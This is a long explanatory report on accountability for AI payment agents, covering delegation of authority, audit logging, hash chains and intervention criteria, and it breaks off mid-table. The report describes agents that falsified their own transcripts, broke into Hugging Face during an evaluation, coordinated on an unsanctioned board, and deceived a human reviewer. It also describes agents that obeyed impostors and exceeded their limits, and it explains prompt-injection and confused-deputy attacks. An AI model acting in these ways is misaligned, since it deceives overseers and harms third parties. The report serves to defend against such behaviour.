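Agents can pass on authority as well as use it. Attenuation is the rule that each grant in a delegation chain may narrow authority but never widen it. It can be written as an intersection of sets, which keeps only what all the sets have in common:

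Aₖ = P ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₖ ∩ C

Aₖ is the authority of the agent at hop k, P is the set of actions the principal may take, G₁ to Gₖ are the grants made up to that hop, and C is what the organisation's policy allows at the time of the request. Limits on amounts fit the same formula, since payments of up to €5,000 are a subset of payments of up to €50,000.

The wholesaler's agent has no sub-agents. Suppose the company gives it two, which would create a new configuration. A matching agent compares invoices with orders, and it can call a records agent to look up suppliers. The permissions, again invented, are:

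| | Read supplier records | Edit bank details | Prepare payments | Release payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director (P) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to €50,000 |
| Grant to the payments agent (G₁) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to €5,000 |
| Grant to the matching agent (G₂) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grant to the records agent (G₃) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Current policy for agents (C) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to €5,000 |
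| **Authority of the records agent (A₃)** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** | **No** |

An invoice arrives with a new account number. The matching agent asks the records agent to update the supplier's record and grants it permission to edit bank details. When the records agent calls the editing tool, the tool rejects the call because the matching agent never received that permission and so could not pass it on. The finance director and the payments agent both have the permission. A tool that checked only the last grant, or only the director's authority, would have changed the account.

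The formula should include current policy because the permissions listed in a token can go out of date. If on Tuesday morning the wholesaler bans all agents from editing bank details, the payments agent's next attempt should fail even if its token from Monday still lists the permission. *Overlaying Governance* does this by requiring every action to pass both the delegation check and the organisation's existing access rules. It treats a delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "valid only on secure hardware", that the system checks at each request.

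Some kinds of token prevent holders from passing on more authority than they received. For example, anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction to it before handing it on, but cannot remove one. Tallam describes a newer design by Prakash, in which each agent adds a signed block to the token. Prakash's implementation checked a token in 0.049 milliseconds, so speed need not be an obstacle, and it rejected all 600 attempted attacks.

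Token exchange gives weaker protection. A token can list the earlier agents in the chain, but under the standard, tools must ignore them when granting or denying access. The issuing server has to work out the intersection of permissions before it creates the token, and the standard leaves that to the server's policy.

To test a chain of authority, an assessor can pick twenty past payments, including some made in the middle of the night, and ask staff to identify the person, grants and policy version behind each. This test depends on adequate logs. The assessor can also send the editing tool a request with the records agent's token and see whether the tool rejects it.

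The formula has a gap because it applies to one action at a time. If the payments agent gave four sub-agents a daily allowance of €150,000 each, no single grant would exceed the agent's own allowance, but together the sub-agents could spend €600,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the amount against both the per-payment limit and the total before issuing a single-use credential.

### Work with no person present

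A timer started the 2:10 a.m. run without a request from anyone. OAuth allows this because its designers wanted access to continue while the user is offline. The wholesaler still needs a person to authorize the work in advance by signing a standing mandate, since neither a timer nor "the system" can be a principal. The mandate should specify the amounts, the suppliers, the timetable and an end date. Each run then receives a short-lived token that refers to the mandate, so the wholesaler can trace a payment to the run, then to the mandate, and then to the finance director who signed it.

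The agent should stop paying suppliers on the director's authority once she leaves the company. *Provable Authority* handles this by keeping one versioned record of the powers each person and agent holds in an organisation, and checking it each time someone relies on a grant. More simply, the wholesaler can suspend every mandate a person has signed when that person changes jobs, until a successor signs it.

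A mandate also approves a class of actions, most of which the director will never see. Software must be able to recognise that class. "Routine invoices" is too vague, but "up to €5,000, to a supplier already in the ledger, into an account that is unchanged or confirmed by phone" is specific enough. Ordinary OAuth permissions are usually much coarser. Surapani and colleagues cite `email.send`, which does not restrict the recipient or the purpose. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry the details of a particular transaction.

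The supervisor approves each payment above €5,000 individually. According to *Provable Authority*, the user's signed mandate in Google's Agent Payments Protocol contains a hash of the transaction, so an approval to pay one account cannot be used to pay another. A payment of €1,800 relies only on the director's decision, perhaps made months earlier, to allow payments of that sort. The records should distinguish between these two kinds of approval. Asking the director about each smaller payment would not necessarily be better, because people who see too many prompts start to approve them without reading, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue.

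An agent with memory may also mistake a temporary permission for a lasting one. Suppose the supervisor tells the agent in March that it may pay a certain supplier's invoices without the usual order number "this week", and the agent saves a note. By May the note may look like a general permission. The 90-day limit on notes would not have removed it yet, but the wholesaler's envelope gives notes no authority, and short-lived tokens enforce that rule. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call can be valid as the first step of a task but invalid as the fiftieth, because the task has changed or somebody has already finished it.

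They recommend a permanent identity record for each agent and separate, short-lived permission to act. The record has four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. A retired agent keeps its record so staff can still trace its old payments. A new tool, a changed prompt or a new model version should trigger a review of the agent's permissions, even if no token has expired.

### Several principals and several organisations

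The clerks, the supervisor and the finance director can all give the agent tasks. If it always acts under the director's mandate, a clerk can use it to do things she has no permission to do in the ledger herself. The clerk should therefore be the principal for her own requests, and the agent should have only the permissions that they both have. Where the wholesaler wants two people to agree, the payment software must require approvals from two separate accounts. If one token combined both people's permissions, the agent could act on a single request.

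Permissions can also go wrong without an attacker. Tallam mentions software being updated too slowly when team membership changes. At the wholesaler, a supervisor who moved to the warehouse on Monday might still be able to approve payments on Thursday. The trace would then lead to a real person who no longer had the authority to approve them.

Authority is even harder to trace between companies. Suppose a supplier's agent tells a wholesaler's agent that the supplier has changed banks. South and colleagues want agents in this position to authenticate each other, since an impostor could otherwise submit false claims. But proving that the message came from the supplier's agent does not prove that the supplier authorized the agent to change bank details. Only the supplier's records can establish that, and the wholesaler cannot see them.

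Surapani and colleagues list further open questions for such cases: how quickly one firm learns that another has revoked a permission, how to translate one firm's permissions into another's, how much of the chain to disclose, and who is liable when something goes wrong. Payment companies have begun to work on parts of the problem. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, for instance, authenticates agents to merchants. The wholesaler should keep using a phone call for changes of bank details.

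### What a valid credential cannot show

The records agent, whose edit the tool refused, could still get the account changed by sending the payments agent a message saying, "The supplier's bank details are out of date, please correct them." The payments agent has the permission and a valid token. If it makes the edit, every check succeeds and the attenuation has not prevented the change.

This is another example of the confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a hidden request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user had only asked it to read. The sub-agent then makes the payment by calling the payment tool with a valid credential. The tool can identify its caller, but it cannot detect that an outsider's text caused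 the payment.

The token identifies the person, the agent and the permission, and it stays the same when the agent reads a hidden instruction. A digital signature proves that whoever held a certain key granted the authority. It does not prove that the person wanted this payment, because the model chose to make the payment after she granted the authority, and that choice leaves no cryptographic record. According to Surapani and colleagues, more cryptography cannot solve this problem. Either a person has to confirm the action, or someone has to prove formally that it falls within the original instruction.

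Training a model to rank its deployer's instructions above outside text makes these attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out, and an attacker can keep trying. The harm depends mainly on the authority the agent holds when it reads the text, so the wholesaler should reduce that authority. Surapani and colleagues recommend requiring fresh authorization before an agent that has read untrusted content changes anything.

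The wholesaler can follow this advice only in part, because its agent has to read outsiders' invoices to pay them. But the payment software can take the account number from the supplier record and the maximum amount from the order, and ignore both figures on the invoice. A hidden instruction might still cause the agent to match an invoice to the wrong order, but it could not redirect the payment to an account that isn't in the supplier records. This protection fails if the agent can also edit those records, which is another reason to leave such edits to the clerks, so that the records agent has no other agent to ask for them.

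### Agents that obeyed strangers

The attacks above work only if an agent acts for people who have no authority over it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in six agents that ran around the clock. They built the agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, using Kimi K2.5 as the model for four and Claude Opus 4.6 for two. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a memory that lasted between conversations, email, the chat service Discord and an unrestricted command line. It could also edit its own instructions. Each had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled its permissions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers, most of them not owners, tried to make the agents misbehave.

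The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look harmful, including running commands and transferring files. One researcher invented an urgent problem and got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine of them. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the number and the owner's bank account details.

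A researcher changed his Discord display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent noticed that his user ID had not changed and refused him in the channel they had already been using. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation, and it accepted him as the owner. It followed his orders to delete its memory and configuration files and give him administrative access.

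In another case, a non-owner persuaded an agent to write a "constitution" with him and to keep a link to it in memory. He could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which the agent had to behave in certain ways. The agent then tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and sent the link to another agent without being asked.

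Other attacks failed. An agent decoded hidden instructions and refused them, ignored commands in an image, and dismissed fake configuration messages. One agent warned another that a researcher was trying the same trick on both. But a successful defence could rest on bad reasoning. When told that someone had taken over the owner's Discord account, two agents checked by asking that same account, which the attacker would have controlled if the claim were true.

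Shapira and colleagues set out to find whether such failures occur, so their eleven case studies give no failure rates. Their agents had far more freedom than a payments agent should have and ran on early-stage software. Newer models may resist some of these attacks. But the researchers think part of the cause is more fundamental, because the agents had no reliable way to tell whom they served and tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful. The instructions named an owner, but the model could not verify who was speaking.

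The wholesaler should therefore have software identify each requester by an account ID that users cannot change, and attach that identity to the request before it reaches the agent. A tester can try to impersonate someone by display name in a new channel, and ask for a supplier's bank details indirectly by requesting the whole email thread. The assessor should also check the agent's prompt and memory for links to documents that outsiders can edit.

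### Gaps in current protocols

No single protocol does everything a trace requires, so a deployer has to combine several mechanisms. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements. OAuth and OpenID Connect give substantial support for explicit delegation and time limits, but only partial support for attributing an action to a chain of principals, and none for attenuation. Capability systems, in which holding a token is itself the right to act, fully guarantee attenuation within their scope but contribute nothing to attribution. Newer tokens that cover most of the requirements so far exist only as prototypes within single organisations. The ratings are judgements by two of the researchers about the literature they reviewed.

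The weakest area is limiting what an agent can do by combining permitted actions. None of the ten families received more than a partial rating for this. Tallam describes an attack that splits a legitimate-looking request into subtasks that are harmless individually but together break a security policy. The attack succeeded in 71 per cent of attempts across 14 business scenarios. Spending across several actions is easier to track, because software can add up the amounts. It is harder to detect that an agent has worked out a supplier's profit margin from three documents that a clerk was entitled to see separately.

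Firms also have no shared vocabulary for describing a task's purpose. One firm's software may record that an agent is "reconciling an account", but another firm's tool cannot determine from that phrase whether the task includes changing an address. The receiving tool therefore cannot verify that each grant in the chain was narrower than the one before.

These protocols also cannot establish that the principal wanted a particular action. For a large payment, the supervisor's approval of the exact amount and account comes close to doing so. The agent's 1,280 or more small payments a month can be traced only to a mandate. When the finance director signs it, she should know that she is answering for payments nobody will have looked at.

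## Keep records from which an action can be reconstructed

The finance director can answer for payments made under her mandate only if someone can find out afterwards what happened and why. For the €4,800 payment at 2:10 a.m., the wholesaler's log records little more than the agent's name, the amount and the time.

### The record of one payment

A fuller record of that payment could look like this (all entries are invented):

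| Field | Entry | What an assessor cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 May 2026, 02:10:04 (00:10:04 UTC) | Whether a required phone call came before the payment |
| Agent and configuration | Payments agent, configuration 14: vendor release 2.3, prompt version 7 | Which test results apply |
| Principal and grant | Finance director; mandate 3, signed 2 March, up to €5,000 a payment; token number 88120 | Whose authority the agent used |
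| Triggering input | Nightly timer; emailed invoice 20871; no memory notes read | Whether an outsider's text set off the action |
| Tool call and parameters | Release €4,800.00 to supplier 417, account ending 3382, for order 4471; account last changed on 11 May at 15:52, event 90312 | What the agent requested, and where the account number came from |
| Policy decision | Rule set 5: rule 1 allowed the payment; the software did not check rules 2 to 5 | Whether a check passed or never ran |
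| Approval | None required, none given | Whether a person saw the payment |
| Result and reversal | Bank accepted at 02:10:07; a clerk requested a recall at 09:35; the bank recovered nothing | Whether the request took effect, and whether anyone undid it |

Event 90312 refers to a second record, in the same format, of the change of bank details. That record shows that the agent edited the account itself after receiving an email from an address the supplier had never used. The mandate allowed the edit, and no clerk had phoned the supplier. Without asking anyone who works on the agent, the assessor now knows on whose authority the money was sent and how it went to the wrong account.

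The wholesaler also needs records of payments that the agent held or the software blocked. It has to keep old prompts, rule sets and mandates too, because a reference to prompt version 7 is of little use once somebody has overwritten that version.

Logs tend to record people's actions least well. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual fields, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work. The paper proposes also recording when authority passes from one party to another, where a person checked the work, and who was responsible for the final decision. It illustrates the proposal with a synthetic hiring case and a real legal dispute between a passenger and Air Canada. For the wholesaler's €7,000 payment, the entry "approved by the supervisor" is not enough because it omits what the supervisor saw. If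 the approval screen displayed the supplier's name but not the account number, the supervisor never gave the approval of the account that rule 1 requires.

### Identifiers that several systems share

The payment software, the ledger and the bank keep separate records, and an assessor needs a way to match them. When a run starts, the software can give it a number and include that number in every call. If the agent hands work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's records contain the same run number and the number of the step that called it, so the assessor can rebuild the whole tree of calls.

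The wholesaler cannot make its bank or suppliers store its run numbers, but it can put a unique code in the reference field of each payment, and that code appears on both firms' statements. Without a shared code, two organisations have to match their records using whatever details happen to appear in both.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 two companies had to do this. Agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were undergoing an internal evaluation of their cyber capabilities and were not in customer use. They ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in its products, so the case gives no estimate of how often customers' agents do such things. It does show how hard it can be to find out whose agent acted. The dates up to 21 July come from the companies' own accounts:

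| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI's agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | They compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity by its agents; nobody yet connects it with Hugging Face |
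| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | Independent investigators publish their findings |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a timeline of the intruder's actions, built from more than 17,000 logged events, and a map of the credentials involved, but the company did not know which model was behind the actions. Its later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face built it by matching its platform's logs with the agents' own logs, which it recovered from a machine they had used.

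Three coincidences revealed that OpenAI and Hugging Face were looking at the same incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The companies had been in contact on 17 July without either realising the connection.

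OpenAI also had trouble telling agents apart internally, because many research agents had used the same credential for an internal software store. OpenAI began removing the shared credential from new work only in early July.

### What the investigators could recover

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

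The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To check how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. But most transcripts had small gaps, so the set covered only a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

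About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that an agent had deliberately falsified to show a different command from the one that ran. The investigators found only small and obvious experiments of this kind, but could not rule out subtler ones.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. The investigators estimate that this used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them. The broad findings are probably sound because they rest on many transcripts and messages, but individual anecdotes call for more caution.

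The wholesaler is in an easier position, because a person can read the whole record of one invoice. But it has to store the time of each action as it happens. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct such timestamps with the time and computing power available.

### Keep the log out of the agent's reach

The agents falsified entries because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts. A payments agent could also learn to falsify entries if its vendor trains it on scores from its own log. Some of the agents at OpenAI found log files in their workspace that they could edit or delete, but correctly concluded that these were not the real transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in changing the real transcripts after they were recorded.

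The agent should therefore have no permission to write to the log or delete from it. The log can still contain false entries if it only repeats what the agent's side reports, so the system that carries out an action has to write its own record of it. If the agent's transcript shows a payment of €480 but the payment software recorded €4,800, the wholesaler can see that something is wrong.

People can tamper with logs too, including the administrators who run them. A hash chain makes such changes detectable:

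hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is record number i, and H is a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each fingerprint hᵢ depends on the record and on the fingerprint before it. If someone changes the account number in record 500, that record's fingerprint changes, and the fingerprint stored for record 501 is no longer correct. A program that recomputes the chain every night will find the mismatch.

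Someone with full access to the log could alter a record and recompute all the later fingerprints in moments. The wholesaler therefore has to send the latest fingerprint somewhere that person cannot reach, for example to its outside accountants once an hour. They could then avoid a mismatch only by limiting their changes to records made since the last copy was sent. The chain does not protect against records that were false from the start or were never written.

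### The model's explanation of its own action

Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and the log can include it. At OpenAI, this reasoning helped reveal a mistaken belief that a list of actions alone would not have shown. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. After reading the agents' reasoning and messages, Wijk and colleagues thought that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

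But the reasoning is text that the model produces, and it may not describe what caused the action. A model may leave out something that influenced it, or give a good reason for an action it would have taken anyway. It may also write differently if it expects someone to read the text. The agents at OpenAI seemed to assume that the scorer would not look at their reasoning, and the investigators do not know why.

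The assessor can test an agent's explanation by changing the input. If the agent writes that it paid an invoice because the amount matched the order, the assessor can run the same case ten times with an order for a different amount. If the agent still pays, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. If it stops, the explanation becomes more credible, though another cause may still have played a part. The log should keep the agent's reasoning in a separate field, marked as the model's statement. An entry such as "the supplier has confirmed the account" does not replace a clerk's record of the call.

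### Fifty past actions

A log should let someone outside the team reconstruct an action. To test this, the assessor draws 50 past payments at random and gives them to an outsider, such as an internal auditor from another department. For each payment, the auditor has ten minutes to identify the person who authorized it, the input that started it and the rule that allowed it. She may use the log and the documents it refers to, but may not ask the people who run the agent. The test takes a little over eight hours.

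The sample should come from the bank statement, because a sample drawn from the log would miss any payment that wasn't logged. Someone other than the auditor should prepare the correct answers beforehand, because an auditor can confidently name the wrong person. The correct answer may be that nobody had the authority, and an auditor who finds this should get credit for it.

If she succeeds with 47 of the 50, the rate is 94 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 84 to 98 per cent (by the Wilson method, which works well for small samples). So roughly 40 to 320 of the 2,000 payments a month may be untraceable. The same rate in a sample of 200 would narrow the interval to 90 to 97 per cent, but the test would take about four days. The 20 or so payments a month that follow a change of bank details are few enough to test in full.

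The three failures show the wholesaler what to repair. In the first, two supervisors share a login, so the auditor cannot tell which of them approved the payment. In the second, the record refers to a rule set that nobody kept. In the third, she finds everything, but it takes her 40 minutes because the bank uses a different reference number. A payment with no record would be more serious, because it would suggest that the agent or a person can reach the bank without going through the payment software. In that case the wholesaler should stop automatic payments until it has found the route, whatever the overall rate.

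### Can responsibility be calculated?

A trace leads to the person who authorized a payment, but several parties may have contributed to the loss. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want records that let someone calculate each party's contribution. They use "provenance" to mean the history of the agent's actions and their causes, which is broader than the origin of the model. They think this history must be quantifiable, traceable, and available early enough for someone to intervene.

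They define the causal contribution of a party p to a harm ω as:

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

τ is the sequence of events that took place, and τ₋ₚ is the same sequence with p's decisions removed or neutralised. For the stolen €4,800, the wholesaler could replay the case in a simulation (the figures are invented). With the agent as it was, the money is lost every time. Without the agent's permission to edit bank details, which the wholesaler granted, it is never lost, so the wholesaler's κ is 1. With the original open-weight model in place of the vendor's fine-tuned version, it is lost in 60 per cent of replays, so the vendor's κ is 0.4.

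A party's responsibility is then proportional to κ, but only for harms it could reasonably have foreseen. If the wholesaler and the vendor could both have foreseen this harm, and they bear all the responsibility between them, the wholesaler's share is 1/1.4, or 71 per cent, and the vendor's is 29 per cent. If the vendor could not have foreseen it, its share is zero. A larger table, the "responsibility tensor", divides the shares further by legal, moral, professional and other dimensions, which the parties weight for their own field.

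The paper's most practical addition is evidence of what each party could have foreseen. The wholesaler's log should include what each party knew and when, such as the vendor's warnings and the monitor's 4 p.m. alert about the new bank details. Hu and colleagues also want every component assigned to a responsible party before deployment, with that party's obligations in writing. Ordinary records are enough for both.

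The calculation is less convincing. If the fraudster had also emailed a clerk who was about to make the same change, removing either the agent or the clerk alone would leave the loss just as likely, so κ would be zero for both. The formula also allows for a residual share for institutions such as regulators, but provides no independent way to determine its size.

The researchers' experiments support a narrower claim, that records from early in a run can predict whether it will fail. Monitors they trained on records from four agent benchmarks did this much better than chance. In web-browsing tasks, for example, repeated clicking without typing was a warning sign that appeared on average 40 per cent of the way through a run. But predicting a failure does not measure who caused it, and in the paper's example the researchers themselves judged which party each warning sign pointed to.

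Hu and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records cost money and may favour large firms. They reply that the real obstacle to using agents is a lack of trust, and that such records would build trust. That may be true of the industry, but a small wholesaler still has to pay for the replays. A contract that specifies who bears which losses is cheaper. It requires a reliable record of events but no value for κ.

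### Legal duties and privacy

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification: the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not expressly require other systems to record the principal or the grant, so a log could comply with the law and still fail the test with 50 payments.

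*Article 19* of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular on data protection, provides otherwise. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* lists the same six-month minimum among deployers' duties. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the postponed dates (2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for products) apply to both providers and deployers.

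These requirements don't apply to the wholesaler, because its agent is not high-risk. Keeping logs for only six months would be too short for the wholesaler anyway, because an auditor who examines January's payments the following spring would find no logs of them.

Keeping records longer conflicts with privacy. The emails and invoices contain the names and bank details of sole traders, and the approval records show when each clerk was working. A log containing passwords or tokens would also be worth stealing, so it should store a token's number and never the token itself. Anyone who analyses the log also sees its contents. Hugging Face examined its intruder's actions with an open-weight model on its own machines, partly because commercial models had refused the work. This kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

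The wholesaler can reduce the conflict by keeping two stores. The main log holds the times, amounts, approvals and reference numbers, with a fingerprint of each email or invoice. The documents go into a separate store that few people can open. The hash chain covers only the fingerprints, so the wholesaler can delete an old email without breaking it. The software should add a secret random value to each document before computing its fingerprint, and delete the value when it deletes the document. Otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short document, compute the fingerprint and check whether it matches the one in the log.

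The wholesaler might keep the documents for 18 months, to cover the annual audit, and the main log for as long as accounting law requires. After the documents are deleted, an assessor could still tell from the log that an email arrived before the agent changed an account, but could no longer read what the email requested.

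## Set the criteria for intervention

The monitor flagged the new bank details at about four in the afternoon, but the €4,800 payment still went out ten hours later because nobody had decided what anyone had to do after such an alert. An intervention criterion must specify in advance a trigger, who or what acts on it, a time limit, and a condition for letting the agent resume.

### A ladder of responses

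IMDA advises deployers to match the response to the alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one may require halting the agent until a person has looked at it, and a catastrophic malfunction calls for termination and a fallback. The wholesaler can use finer steps, because its agent can often continue with most of its work while one part is under restriction. All the figures in its ladder are invented:

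| Response | Trigger | Who or what acts | Time limit | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Every tool call, including blocked ones | Payment software and ledger | At once | None; the agent keeps working |
| Alert | A change of bank details, or an invoice the monitor finds unusual | The monitor holds an unusual invoice and tells a clerk | Two hours; then the software holds all payments to that supplier | The clerk closes the alert and gives a reason |
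| Require approval | A payment above €5,000, or one that rule 4 or 5 stops | The software holds the payment; the supervisor decides | One working day, then a deputy decides; the hold never lapses | Approval of that amount and that account |
| Narrow permissions | Three wrong payments in the monthly sample of 200 | The software cuts the agent's limit from €5,000 to €500 | One hour after the third finding | The supervisor knows the cause, and the agent passes new tests |
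| Pause | A payment into an unconfirmed account, a bank payment missing from the log, or ten alerts in a day | The software stops all releases; clerks pay urgent invoices | At once; the supervisor starts a review within four working hours | The finance director agrees in writing |
| Roll back | A new configuration fails a case that the old one passed, or the agent has damaged records | Engineers restore the last approved configuration; clerks correct records and ask the bank for recalls | One hour for recalls, one day for the configuration | The restored configuration passes its tests |
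| Shut down | Signs of a stolen credential, or an attempt to alter the log | The person on call revokes the agent's credentials | Five minutes | A new assessment and a new approval |

Under this ladder, the four o'clock alert would have become a hold at six, eight hours before the payment. With the time limit, an unanswered alert leads to a stronger response instead of staying in a queue.

Software may tighten restrictions on the agent automatically, but only a person should relax them. An unnecessary pause wastes some clerks' time, whereas an agent that restarts too early can lose money. If the system could restart on its own, an attacker would only need to wait for the pause to end.

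A pause leaves the agent's memory, credentials and queue in place, so it can continue later. But a pause may interrupt a payment, and under rule 7 the agent must then check with the bank before it tries again. A shutdown removes the credentials, so it is the right response when somebody else may be using them.

Engineers can roll an agent back to an old prompt or model version in minutes, but that doesn't undo what the agent has already done. *The API was built for applications*, a commentary in SC Media, describes a case from Melbourne in which a man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other members' places, and it cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. It could not reverse the cancellation. The deployer needs to intervene before the agent takes an action like this, because rollback will not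 help afterwards.

Every response that pauses the agent, or goes further, also needs a fallback. The agent handles about 95 invoices each working day. If a clerk needs six minutes to check and pay one, a day's pause creates nine and a half hours of manual work. A wholesaler that has not planned for this will be tempted to restart the agent before anyone knows what went wrong.

Approval can fail because the agent may influence the person who approves. In AISI's cyber tests in July, according to SC Media, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to accept it. The approval screen should therefore take the amount and the account from the payment software, not from the agent's summary. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the agent for a related reason,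 so that the agent cannot alter a payment after someone has approved it.

### Fixed rules, statistics and single events

A fixed rule applies to a class of consequential or irreversible actions, such as payments above €5,000. It works from the first payment, needs no estimate of how often the agent fails, and gives a tester an exact result to check. Besides high-stakes and irreversible actions, IMDA suggests requiring approval for outliers, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median, and for actions that exceed limits individual users set for themselves. However, fixed rules cover only what somebody foresaw. They also apply to every action in the class, harmless or not, so having many rules produces many approval requests.

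A statistical threshold reacts to a change in a rate. It can reveal drift, a gradual change in the agent's behaviour or in the invoices it receives, even if no single payment looks alarming. Suppose the clerks check a random sample of 200 payments a month and miss nothing in it. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the sample contains one wrong payment on average. The wholesaler can act on three errors or wait for a fourth:

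| Errors that trigger a response | Chance of a false alarm in a month (true rate 0.5%) | Chance of noticing within a month that the rate has risen to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8%, or about once a year | 76% |
| 4 | 2%, or about once in four and a half years | 57% |

The wholesaler chose a threshold of three because one unnecessary restriction a year does little harm. Even with that threshold, a fourfold increase in errors has about a one-in-four chance of going undetected for a whole month, in which the agent would make some 40 wrong payments. Statistical thresholds are too slow to protect against a single large loss.

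Some figures change sooner than the error rate because nobody has to check a payment first. They include the number of blocked calls, the number of steps per invoice, and the share of invoices the agent refers to a clerk. A fall in these figures can be as worrying as a rise. If the agent normally refers 8 per cent of invoices but refers only 2 per cent one week, the invoices may have become simpler, or the agent may have stopped detecting problems.

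None of these thresholds has a standard value. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST. They describe best practices and validated methods for monitoring as still at an early stage, list drift detection among the unsolved problems, and treat how often to monitor as an open question. The wholesaler has to start with guesses and adjust them after a few months.

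The remaining kind of trigger is a single event that stops the agent at once. It suits events that should never happen in proper operation, such as an attempt to alter the log. One occurrence is strong evidence of a fault or an attack, and waiting for a second would let it continue. It is hard to choose events that outsiders cannot cause. If every invoice with a hidden command stopped the agent, anyone could halt the wholesaler's payments by emailing one. It is enough to hold such an invoice and alert a clerk, and to stop the agent only if it acts on the command.

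### The agent's own confidence

A deployer could also tell the agent to ask for help whenever it is unsure. This takes almost no effort and catches many ordinary problems, such as a blurred scan. It is weak as the only trigger, because the same model produces both the decision and the confidence in it from the same input.

Suppose the agent makes ten harmful errors in a month. Six involve unclear invoices, for which the agent reports low confidence, and four involve convincing forgeries, for which it reports high confidence. A confidence threshold would catch the first six errors but miss the forgeries, which account for most of the money lost.

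The meaning of a confidence score can also change. If the vendor trains the model further and it begins to report 95 per cent confidence where it used to report 85, a 90 per cent threshold will let through payments that it used to stop, even though the agent is no more accurate. IMDA recommends showing reviewers a confidence score as additional information. A sensible arrangement lets low confidence add a review but never lets high confidence remove one.

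### When a review pays for itself

Fixed rules need a limit, and the wholesaler's €5,000 was a round number. A short calculation gives a better starting point. Let p be the chance that a payment contains a harmful error, L the loss if it does, d the share of errors that reviewers catch, and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, the wholesaler pays c and still loses money on the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The review is worthwhile if this is the smaller of the two:

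c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L, which simplifies to **p × L × d > c**

Assume p is 0.5 per cent, reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, and a review takes six minutes at €40 an hour, or €4. If an error loses the whole payment, a review saves more than it costs when L is above 4 / (0.005 × 0.6), or about €1,333. For a payment of €4,800, spending €4 avoids an expected loss of €14.40. Even the average invoice of €1,800 exceeds this threshold, so on these figures the €5,000 limit is much too high.

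The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Situation | p | d | Review pays above |
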